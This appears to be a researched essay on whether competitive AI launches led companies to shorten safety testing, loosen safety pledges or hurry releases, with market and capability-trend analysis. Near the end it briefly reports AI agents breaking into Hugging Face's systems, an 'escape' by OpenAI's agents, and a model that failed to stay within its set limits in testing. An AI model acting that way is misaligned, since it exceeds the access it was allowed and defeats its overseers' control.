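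Google kept some safeguards, such as opening Bard to a limited group of users at first, with warnings. Some employees told Bloomberg that the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and Fortune (2023) found it tamer than Bing. Two years later, some of the current and former employees who spoke to WIRED also described Google lowering its guardrails to catch up. Their accounts are weaker evidence than the recording and messages from the time, because they were looking back after the race had become famous.

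### Microsoft's staff had objected months earlier

In about May 2022, some six months before ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft employees, including ethics specialists, warned in writing that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Satya Nadella decided that summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use it. That autumn, Microsoft also began breaking up one of its largest technology ethics teams, moving most members to other groups in October. ChatGPT's launch did not cause these decisions, because they came before it.

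The remaining members joined daily meetings with the staff racing to finish the Bing chatbot. After its February 2023 launch, they recorded further worries, including that users might think the chatbot was human. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March. The company said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics, and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

Microsoft's chatbot misbehaved within days of launch. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft found that long conversations confused the system, and on 17 February, ten days after presenting it, limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. A user of the test version had complained about the chatbot's behaviour the previous November, so the company could have learned of the problem sooner.

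Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested the new Bing in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. So Microsoft was already skipping a safety check before ChatGPT became popular.

ChatGPT probably made Microsoft more willing to launch quickly. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to stop and worry about problems they could fix later. He argued that the first company to launch in a new market wins in the long run, even if it is only weeks ahead. But he was writing after Bing's launch, and the email doesn't show whether his colleagues dropped any checks as a result. Nadella's plans also dated from the previous summer, so Microsoft might well have hurried even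 without ChatGPT.

Meta could draw a different lesson from ChatGPT. Three months earlier, it had released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which got little response. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in January 2023 that BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", for example by changing the subject when users asked about religion. OpenAI had shown that people preferred a chatbot that would discuss such things. A company could conclude from this that it should relax its content rules, even if it were in no hurry.

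### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The evidence after R1 is plentiful, but nearly all of it has an earlier precedent.

| Change | Date | Days after R1 | What connects it with R1 | Earlier precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety document | 25 March 2025 | 64 | Nothing stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash, first released in December 2024 |
| Testers say OpenAI gives them only days | 11 April 2025 | 81 | One second-hand account mentions DeepSeek | About a week for GPT-4o, May 2024 |
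| OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival lacks them | 15 April 2025 | 85 | DeepSeek not named | A similar clause at Anthropic, October 2024 |
| Anthropic narrows its promise to pause | 24 February 2026 | 400 | Nothing stated | Claude, held back only until others launched |

Timing alone can't show that R1 caused these changes. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. A company that relaxed its safeguards that spring may have been responding to DeepSeek, the new administration, both or neither.

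On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times published testers' complaints in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to a ZDNET article reposted by Jikguard as *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken months. OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4, and testers had found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. Some of those testing o3 had less than a week, so they were unlikely to find similar hidden capabilities if o3 had them.

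The testers also criticised what OpenAI was testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for dangerous tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, to see what a determined person could get out of them. It had done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested intermediate versions of a model instead of the released one. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical and that automation had made testing more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness.

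Automation could explain some of the reduction, since a computer can run a standard set of questions overnight. But it can't replace the weeks people spend finding abilities nobody thought to test for. The experience with GPT-4 is a reason to take the complaint seriously.

Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on which competitors worried OpenAI. The Decoder and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* both list Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Only ZDNET's version mentions DeepSeek, as an example of a competitor with open weights. Since the other two lists match, ZDNET's writer may have added DeepSeek to explain the story to readers who had been hearing about the company for months.

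OpenAI had also shortened its tests before R1. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week that May to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left that month and accused the company of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). The fall from six months to a week had happened at least eight months before DeepSeek released R1. The figures are not fully comparable, because GPT-4o and o3 are different kinds of model and the testers may have had different jobs, but they give no evidence of a sudden change in January 2025.

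Shorter testing doesn't necessarily mean an earlier launch either. OpenAI released o3 later than planned. Perhaps the model took longer to finish than expected, and OpenAI shortened testing, which usually comes last, to make up the time. Competition would still matter in that case, because a company without rivals could delay the launch further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said it had early versions of o3 for about three weeks, longer than the testers quoted by the newspaper but far less than six months.

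### Google's missing document

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits. In July 2023 it had promised the White House it would publish such reports for significant new models. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and outside experts complained that it contained little about safety.

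Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published the model card because the release was "experimental", and that it had already tested the model's safety. Google had also called Bard an experiment two years earlier, which helped it pass internal review. The label allows a company to release a model to the public without treating the release as a full launch.

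If Doshi is right about the testing, Google was less open but not necessarily less careful. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was less careful, because Google hadn't published the document that would have shown them. Google's habit of releasing models without a card also predated R1. It released Gemini 2.0 Flash experimentally in December 2024 and still hadn't published a card for it when TechCrunch asked.

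A better example of a possible reaction at Google is a memo that its co-founder Sergey Brin sent to the Gemini staff in late February 2025, five weeks after R1's release. Brin wrote that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that Google could not keep building "nanny products" overrun with filters. He was asking for both weaker safeguards and more speed. But the published passages don't mention DeepSeek, and Brin could have been thinking of OpenAI, which had launched three notable products in the previous five weeks.

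### Promises that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A new clause says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

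Without those conditions, such a clause would make every developer as careless as the least careful one. Suppose A and B both have strong safeguards and will relax them if a competitor releases something dangerous without any. If C does so, A relaxes its safeguards, which gives B a second reason to relax its own. That one release would make both companies less careful without changing any launch date. OpenAI's conditions limit how far this can go, but OpenAI itself decides whether they have been met.

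The clause is the replaceability argument in the form of a company rule.

R1 looks like the kind of release OpenAI had in mind, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. But R1 probably would not have triggered the clause, which covers high-risk systems. OpenAI had rated o1, the model DeepSeek claimed to match, as medium risk. Anthropic had added a similar provision to its own policy in October 2024. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI could have copied the idea from Anthropic even without R1.

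Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing the training of stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that it narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic would delay a potentially catastrophic model. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

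The change came 400 days after R1, and nothing in these accounts links the two. By then OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies were close behind Anthropic, and a rule about its lead applies to its lead over all of them. The new condition also resembles how Anthropic had treated Claude, which it held back only until a competitor launched. In 2026, Anthropic stopped promising anything stronger than that.

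In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed DeepSeek. It is a campaigning organisation that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it grades strictly. Its finding fits steadily growing competition better than a reaction to one release, because the weakening continued long after the alarm about R1 had passed.

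### Alarm also led to new safeguards

ChatGPT's success also frightened people outside the industry. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, and Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT soon after. That July seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, promised the White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. Biden signed his executive order in October, and Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced models in November. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) traces the worldwide debate and the surge of investment to ChatGPT's launch.

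Some of this was coming anyway. The European Union proposed its AI law in 2021. Ellen Goodman, who worked on a US government inquiry into AI accountability, said it began before ChatGPT came out, although the government published its questions in April 2023 (Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman*). The testing institutes are harder to explain without ChatGPT, since few politicians had thought about language models before they could use one.

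Companies could also drop these commitments easily. Sixteen companies, including the seven that had made promises to the White House, made further pledges at a Seoul summit in May 2024, but according to the wiki page *Racing Dynamics*, nobody could enforce them. OpenAI's agreement to let the US institute test its models was voluntary, and ZDNET reported in April 2025 that such agreements had "quietly fallen away" under Trump. Google's late model card broke the spirit of a promise it had made less than two years earlier.

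Even so, some companies became more careful after R1, at least about the most dangerous capabilities. The clearest case is gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI probably would not have released when it did without R1. In July 2025 Altman postponed it to run more safety tests. OpenAI then trained a version to be harmful in biology and cyber attacks, to see what an outsider might do with the weights, and reported that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Three months earlier, testers had complained that OpenAI was skipping this kind of test. OpenAI knew it could not recall the weights after publishing them, which may explain why the product most clearly linked to R1 got more testing.

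Anthropic also strengthened its protections against biological misuse when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months after R1, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Its policy worked as intended in this case, though Anthropic had to judge its own model.

Competitors worked together in 2025 as well. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns of a race in which companies sacrifice safety for the next product, but he also lists signs of cooperation. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, announced an agreement to share information about risks. Felstead notes that few details of the agreement are public, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share. OpenAI and Anthropic later tested each other's models, which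 is stronger evidence of cooperation because each company let a direct rival look for faults in its product and publish what it found. Felstead argues that companies would cooperate more if they did not fear antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors.

By the summer of 2026 the US government was involved again. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models had both received the government's go-ahead before wide release, which would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. According to Tech Policy Press, Google has proposed an industry-funded body, supervised by a federal agency, to oversee audits of advanced models before release. Company policies alone would not have shown this change, since Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February but was clearing a model with the government by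 July.

The latest promise began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators a place inside their organisations, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not anyone else did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged within days that OpenAI would match the commitment. A competitor can therefore prompt a company to promise more care as well as less.

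OpenAI had other reasons to agree, however. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of that month, 330 OpenAI employees and 533 Anthropic employees had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to a copy of the signatory list posted online (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Altman may have matched Amodei's offer mainly because his own employees and the public already wanted something like it.

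On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor may also see much less than an evaluator who works inside a company while it is building a model, so the accord, though broader, doesn't replace the earlier September pledge.

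On 28 September, two days before Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. OpenAI accepted the risk of falling behind, although after the Hugging Face attack, another escape by its agents might have harmed it more than a late release.

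## Do other launches bring the same reactions?

Some other launches bring the same reactions, but ChatGPT and R1 can't show how often. People remember these two launches partly because rivals reacted to them so visibly, and a sample of launches chosen for their famous consequences would overstate how often rivals react.

Most launches pass without a major reaction from rivals. *The February Model Blitz* (Jordamøn, 2026) lists seven new or updated models from five companies in the first three weeks of February 2026, including two that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on the same day. None of the seven is known for starting a race. *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Altman expects OpenAI to declare a "code red", its highest internal alert, once or maybe twice a year. If OpenAI's competitors launch thirty notable models a year, which is only a guess, between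 3% and 7% of those launches would trigger a code red. Smaller reactions are surely more common.

Looking only at famous launches can also miss reactions to lesser-known ones. Few people outside China noticed DeepSeek's V2 in May 2024, but it started a price war in China within nine days. A sound count would require choosing launches by a rule fixed in advance, such as including every model that took first place on a particular index, and only then looking for what rivals did. The cases below weren't chosen this way, but they include launches that seem to have changed little.

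### Kimi K3 and share prices

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that had released a reasoning model on the same day as R1, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight model. It came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared how markets moved around K3 and R1. He calculated the percentage change in closing prices between the first and last days of a short window, which was 24 to 27 January 2025 for R1 and 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3.

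| | R1 window | Kimi K3 window |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not available | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies bore the losses. According to Taboga, R1 brought news about costs. If a company could train and run a strong reasoning model so cheaply, the world might need fewer chips than investors had assumed. K3 was not so cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and running the whole Artificial Analysis index on K3 cost $2,437, only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors learned from K3 that one more company could supply a model of this quality. This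 hurt Zhipu and MiniMax most, because these two Chinese developers sell similar models and lack the other businesses that Alibaba and Tencent have. Before K3, Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index.

Taboga doesn't treat the K3 figures as effects of the release either. That window also fell in an earnings season, investors were marking down chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Such events could have enlarged the falls or hidden part of them, so he doesn't accept the figures even as upper limits. He also chose the windows from market commentary on when prices had moved, and calls their exact boundaries somewhat arbitrary.

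The windows also differ in length. The R1 window covers one trading session, from a Friday's close to the following Monday's, while the K3 window covers two. Commentators write about the days when prices move, so a window drawn from their accounts is likely to contain a large move whatever caused it.

The changes are also not adjusted for market movements. A standard event study estimates how far each share normally moves with the market and counts only the excess. If, for illustration, Nvidia usually moves one and a half times as much as the Nasdaq 100, the index alone would predict a fall of 4.5% in the R1 window and about 4.7% in the K3 window. Nvidia fell 12.5 percentage points more than predicted after R1 and no more than predicted after K3. This correction can remove too much, since Nvidia is part of the index and either release may have pulled down the whole market. Still, Nvidia's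 January fall was unusual on any reasonable assumption, while its July fall may not have been.

Zhipu's 35.1% move is harder to dismiss. But Jordamøn reports that the company's shares had risen 34% in February when it released a model of its own, so they swing widely on news about models.

Share prices show what investors expected, which can differ from what rivals did. Meta's shares rose over the R1 window while the company was reportedly setting up its war rooms. The fear behind Nvidia's fall also turned out to be wrong, at least for the next year, as the company's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

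K3's rivals responded less dramatically than the markets did. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the index, and Google released new models including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Neither company had fallen behind Moonshot in a way that required a response, and Anthropic already had Fable 5 on the market, ahead of K3. According to Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3*, MiniMax was planning to release a 2.7-trillion-parameter model as early as the third quarter, so it had settled on that size before it saw K3. Dawn also reports that Chinese companies are speeding up their releases, but dates the change to Zhipu's previous model.

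K3 may not have been much of a surprise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it several months behind the best closed models and noted that a preliminary estimate of its general ability fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He also observed that many people want another "DeepSeek moment", often to argue against regulation. In one such reaction, reported in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick suggested that K3 and other open-weight models might lead the US government to question whether its reviews should be holding up OpenAI and Anthropic. If that happened, K3 would have made rivals less cautious through its effect on US policy.

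### OpenAI's code red

OpenAI's alarm over Gemini 3 is the closest match to Google's alarm over ChatGPT in December 2022. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and put it into its search engine the same day. On 1 December Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff. According to Goldman, he wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and promised to release a new reasoning model the following week, which he said beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

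The memo shows that OpenAI reacted mostly by redirecting work. It put off advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, and Altman encouraged temporary transfers to the ChatGPT team. Jacobs, in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, adds that the company had already been in a "code orange", one step lower, so it was on alert before Gemini 3. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, report that the code red was due to last eight weeks and end with a second big product update in late January. OpenAI later resumed the postponed work and began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026.

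GPT-5.2 itself was not a product of the code red. OpenAI said outside customers had been testing the model for "several weeks", so it must have completed the model before Altman's memo, as Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. According to Willison (2025) in *GPT-5.2*, the model's training material ends on 31 August, eleven weeks before Gemini 3 came out.

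Accounts conflict on whether competition brought forward the release date of GPT-5.2. According to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December but moved the launch up under pressure from competitors. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Companies rarely admit to hurrying, so The Verge's unnamed sources deserve some weight. Even if they are right, the launch moved up by at most 20 days, because the original plan was also for December.

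Moving a release forward by that much is hard to detect from later release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, GPT-5.1 on 12 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February, at intervals of 97, 29 and 56 days. Had GPT-5.2 come out on 31 December instead, the last two intervals would have been 49 and 36 days, and GPT-5.3-Codex would have arrived on the same date. The shorter intervals might reflect faster development, but they began with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had built before the alarm.

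Altman later disclosed that OpenAI had also declared a code red after R1. This makes the slow progress of its strongest models in early 2025 more significant, because o3 came out after its target window even though the company was at its highest level of alarm. Kahn and colleagues mention another earlier code red over Anthropic's Claude, which drew far less public attention.

Altman says he declares code reds because a competitive threat is like a pandemic, in which acting early matters much more than acting late. A company that believes this will react before it knows how serious a threat is, and will sometimes react strongly to a minor one. That seems to have happened with Gemini 3. Windows Central reports that Altman later said the model had less impact than OpenAI had feared, though it exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products, as DeepSeek had. The strength of such a reaction depends partly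 on the temperament of the company's leaders, so it is weaker evidence of a release's importance than it appears.

### Do companies keep finished models in reserve?

OpenAI could promise a stronger model within a week, and Anthropic responded to K3 within days. One explanation is that both companies were drawing on finished models they had held in reserve, as commentators have speculated, though Taboga found no public evidence of such reserves.

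If such a reserve exists, a rival's launch brings a release forward without speeding up development. The release can move up only once per model, and by no more than the time the company would otherwise have held the model back. A laboratory with a two-month reserve could respond to one launch by releasing a model two months early, but it would then have nothing to release in response to the next launch until it had trained a new model.

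Ordinary scheduling can also produce launches that look like quick responses. If a company launches a notable model every 60 days regardless of what its rivals do, the chance that one of its launches falls within 10 days after a given rival's is 10 in 60, or about 17%. With four such companies on independent schedules, the chance that at least one launches within those 10 days is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. So about half of all launches would appear to draw a quick response even if no company was reacting to the others. The launch of Opus 5 after K3 could easily be such a coincidence. OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day in February 2026, and neither could have built its model in response to the other's.

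It also matters why a model is waiting. Every developer has finished models that it is still testing, and releasing one of these early can mean much less careful testing. A model held in reserve has already passed its checks, so it can be released without any loss of caution. In both cases, outsiders see a strong model arrive suddenly. The customers who had GPT-5.2 for several weeks were helping to test its performance, which suggests that it was still in testing but nearly finished.

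Government testing has recently lengthened the wait between finishing a model and releasing it. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked US companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If Anthropic complied for Opus 5, it must have submitted the model in June, weeks before K3 appeared, so K3 could have affected only the exact release date. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) describes these month-long reviews as slowing US companies. The reviews also mean that a company will usually have a finished model ready when a competitor launches one, even if it never meant to hold one in reserve.

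Some evidence counts against the stronger versions of the reserve hypothesis. A company with a reserve should be able to use it when it is most alarmed, but Meta had nothing better than a struggling Llama 4 to offer after R1. OpenAI did have something better in o3, which it had shown to the public a month before R1, but it still waited until April to release it. The hypothesis fits GPT-5.2 better than either of these cases, and even there it explains a few weeks at most.

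### GPT-4o, DeepSeek V4 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024, reacting in advance to Google's annual conference the next day. The conference date was public, so OpenAI could time its launch to come first, much as Google had announced Bard a day before Microsoft's Bing event. This gave OpenAI a fixed date to meet, and it reportedly squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week.

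The day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o at half the price of its predecessor, Google halved the price of Gemini 1.5 Pro for shorter prompts and demonstrated an assistant that, like GPT-4o, could see and talk. Google can't have built the demonstration overnight and is unlikely to have changed its prices that quickly, so the timing alone doesn't show that it was responding to OpenAI. Neither company released its talking assistant quickly. Google opened its version to subscribers in August, and OpenAI, which had promised its own within weeks, didn't give it to all paying users until late September.

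Google steeply cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash only weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini that July. The timing makes that release more likely to have prompted the cut than the better-known one.

DeepSeek V4 shows that a launch can draw little reaction because people expected it. Reuters reported in January 2026 that DeepSeek was aiming for mid-February, around the Lunar New Year, and Jordamøn describes tracker pages, checklists and a fan site that people made while they waited. DeepSeek released V4 in April, at least six weeks late. It doesn't seem to have caused nearly as much alarm as R1. When K3 appeared three months later, commentators compared it with R1 rather than V4, and Taboga's study does the same. V4's largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters, among the most of any Chinese model, but by June Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model.

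Any effect V4 had on rivals may have come before its launch. Several Chinese companies released models in the weeks when they expected V4, perhaps to get ahead of it or perhaps to time their releases for the holiday. Jordamøn suggests that DeepSeek may have seen the new competition and decided to wait until V4 could stand out. If so, other companies' launches delayed V4, whereas people usually expect a race to speed releases up. V4 may also simply have fallen behind schedule.

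Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview the same month was a different kind of event, because the company declined to release the model generally. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks on 7 April. The company had concluded that Mythos was too good at hacking for a broad release. It gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before others had similar tools.

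In 2022 OpenAI had only heard a rumour about Anthropic's plans, whereas in 2026 Anthropic said publicly that no general release was coming. A week later OpenAI offered vetted security specialists GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model adapted to refuse fewer of their requests. The timing suggests that OpenAI was reacting, at least in its announcement, but it followed Anthropic in restricting access as well as in focusing on cybersecurity. OpenAI had also limited access before, in February, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex a high cyber risk and released it with unusually tight controls.

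The next restricted launch has a competing explanation. In late June OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House. Two weeks earlier the government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had suspended both for everyone the next day. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so one of OpenAI's main competitors had its strongest products off the market for about two and a half weeks. OpenAI could have used that gap to win over Anthropic's customers, but it released GPT-5.6 to very few people, so government pressure evidently outweighed the commercial opportunity on this occasion.

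Moonshot, by contrast, launched K3 two weeks after Fable 5 returned. It said K3 came close to Fable's performance and promised to publish the weights. Moonshot must have started training K3 long before the dispute in Washington, so Anthropic's restraint didn't cause K3, but it didn't persuade Moonshot to hold back either.

### What the reactive launches share

The companies that reacted most strongly saw their customers leaving or expected them to leave. Google earned most of its money from search when ChatGPT appeared. DeepSeek's V2 undercut Chinese companies that were selling similar models to the same developers. Before OpenAI's code red, Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, and visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November for the second time that year. OpenAI's reaction to R1 partly fits this pattern. It gave free users a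 reasoning model soon after R1 became available for free, but kept prices high for its most expensive models while the developers who paid for them stayed.

Mythos Preview may have been the largest advance in ability of any launch here, but ordinary customers couldn't switch to it. V4 and K3 were strong models, but their timing and ability were roughly what people expected from Chinese models. Surprise probably matters too, though it can't be necessary for a strong reaction, because Altman had warned his staff of "rough vibes" from Google a week before the code red.

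Companies that reacted also tended to have a model nearly ready to launch. Google had LaMDA, and OpenAI had o3-mini in January 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. A company may need such a model to react quickly, or only to react in a way that outsiders notice, since a company with nothing to launch can be just as alarmed and show it a year later, if at all.

With so few cases, several other features of the launches could explain the reactions equally well. The explanation based on customers can at least be tested. If it is right, a free product from a company with a billion users should alarm rivals even if its model is ordinary, and a much better model that few people can buy should not.

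## Did AI development as a whole speed up after the launches?

AI development sped up in the years after ChatGPT, but the change doesn't coincide with either launch. The best score on a widely used index of model ability began to rise faster around April 2024, 16 months after ChatGPT and nine months before R1. Capital spending by four of the largest technology companies fell slightly in 2023, then rose by more than half in each of the next two years. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about as fast before ChatGPT as after it. ChatGPT may still have contributed to the speedup, if its effect was slow and came through increased spending. An effect from R1 is harder to see in any of these measures.

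### One line for a whole industry

An outsider can compare what Google or OpenAI did with what that company had planned. The industry as a whole had no plan, and there is no similar industry without ChatGPT to compare it with. When an industry-wide trend changes, anything else that happened at about the same time could be the cause. In the few months before ChatGPT, OpenAI finished training GPT-4, Nvidia began shipping its much faster H100 AI chip, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.

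Lags make the problem worse. Money takes time to become chips, and chips take time to become models, so we shouldn't expect a launch to change the trend immediately. But if we allow a lag of up to 18 months, we can credit ChatGPT with any break in the trend from its launch to the end of May 2024, and R1 with any break from January 2025 onward. Those two spans cover 29 of the 48 months from December 2021 to December 2025, so a break at a random date in that period would have a 60% chance of seeming to result from one of the launches.

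A straight trend line doesn't prove that a launch had no effect, either. If developers would otherwise have run short of money, a launch that brought in more could have kept growth from slowing.

### The capabilities index

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, a benchmark tends to stop distinguishing the best models within one to three years because they all score too high. The institute's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using models that took several of the same tests to link those tests. The index can therefore compare a model from 2022 with one from 2025 even if they have few tests in common. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

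Epoch AI looked for a change of pace among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, using the 17 that set a new best score. It fitted two connected straight lines to those scores, tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and chose the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is roughly 90% faster. The institute is fairly sure that the pace changed, but much less sure by how much or when. Its 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date of the change. ChatGPT launched three and a half months before that range of dates, and R1 launched five months after it.

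The record-setting models give a clearer picture of the timing.

| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 7.2 | 7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 15.7 | 20 |
| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11.7 | 13 |

The best score rose most slowly in the year after ChatGPT, when no model in the data clearly beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before ChatGPT came out. If rivals were developing models faster in 2023, they were catching up to GPT-4. R1 scored 139, three points below o1, and the best score rose more slowly in the eleven months after o1 than in the ten months before it. These rates are rough, because the interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 115 to 133, but they are no evidence of a change in trend in January 2025. In a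 later analysis, Epoch AI describes the best score as rising linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, four months before R1 came out.

The hinge is also a product of the method. Two joined lines must start bending before a sudden jump to reach the top of it, so a hinge in April is compatible with a jump in September. Epoch AI calls a single breakpoint a simple scenario and says that real accelerations may be more gradual. *General capability*, an August 2026 forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same gain in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The post implies that a figure like "90% faster" depends partly on how the statisticians spaced the scale.

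### The length of tasks

The evaluator METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret, a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

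Those estimates, like the index, show progress speeding up around 2024. Epoch AI found a break in METR's data in October 2024, the month after OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, with growth about 40% faster afterwards.

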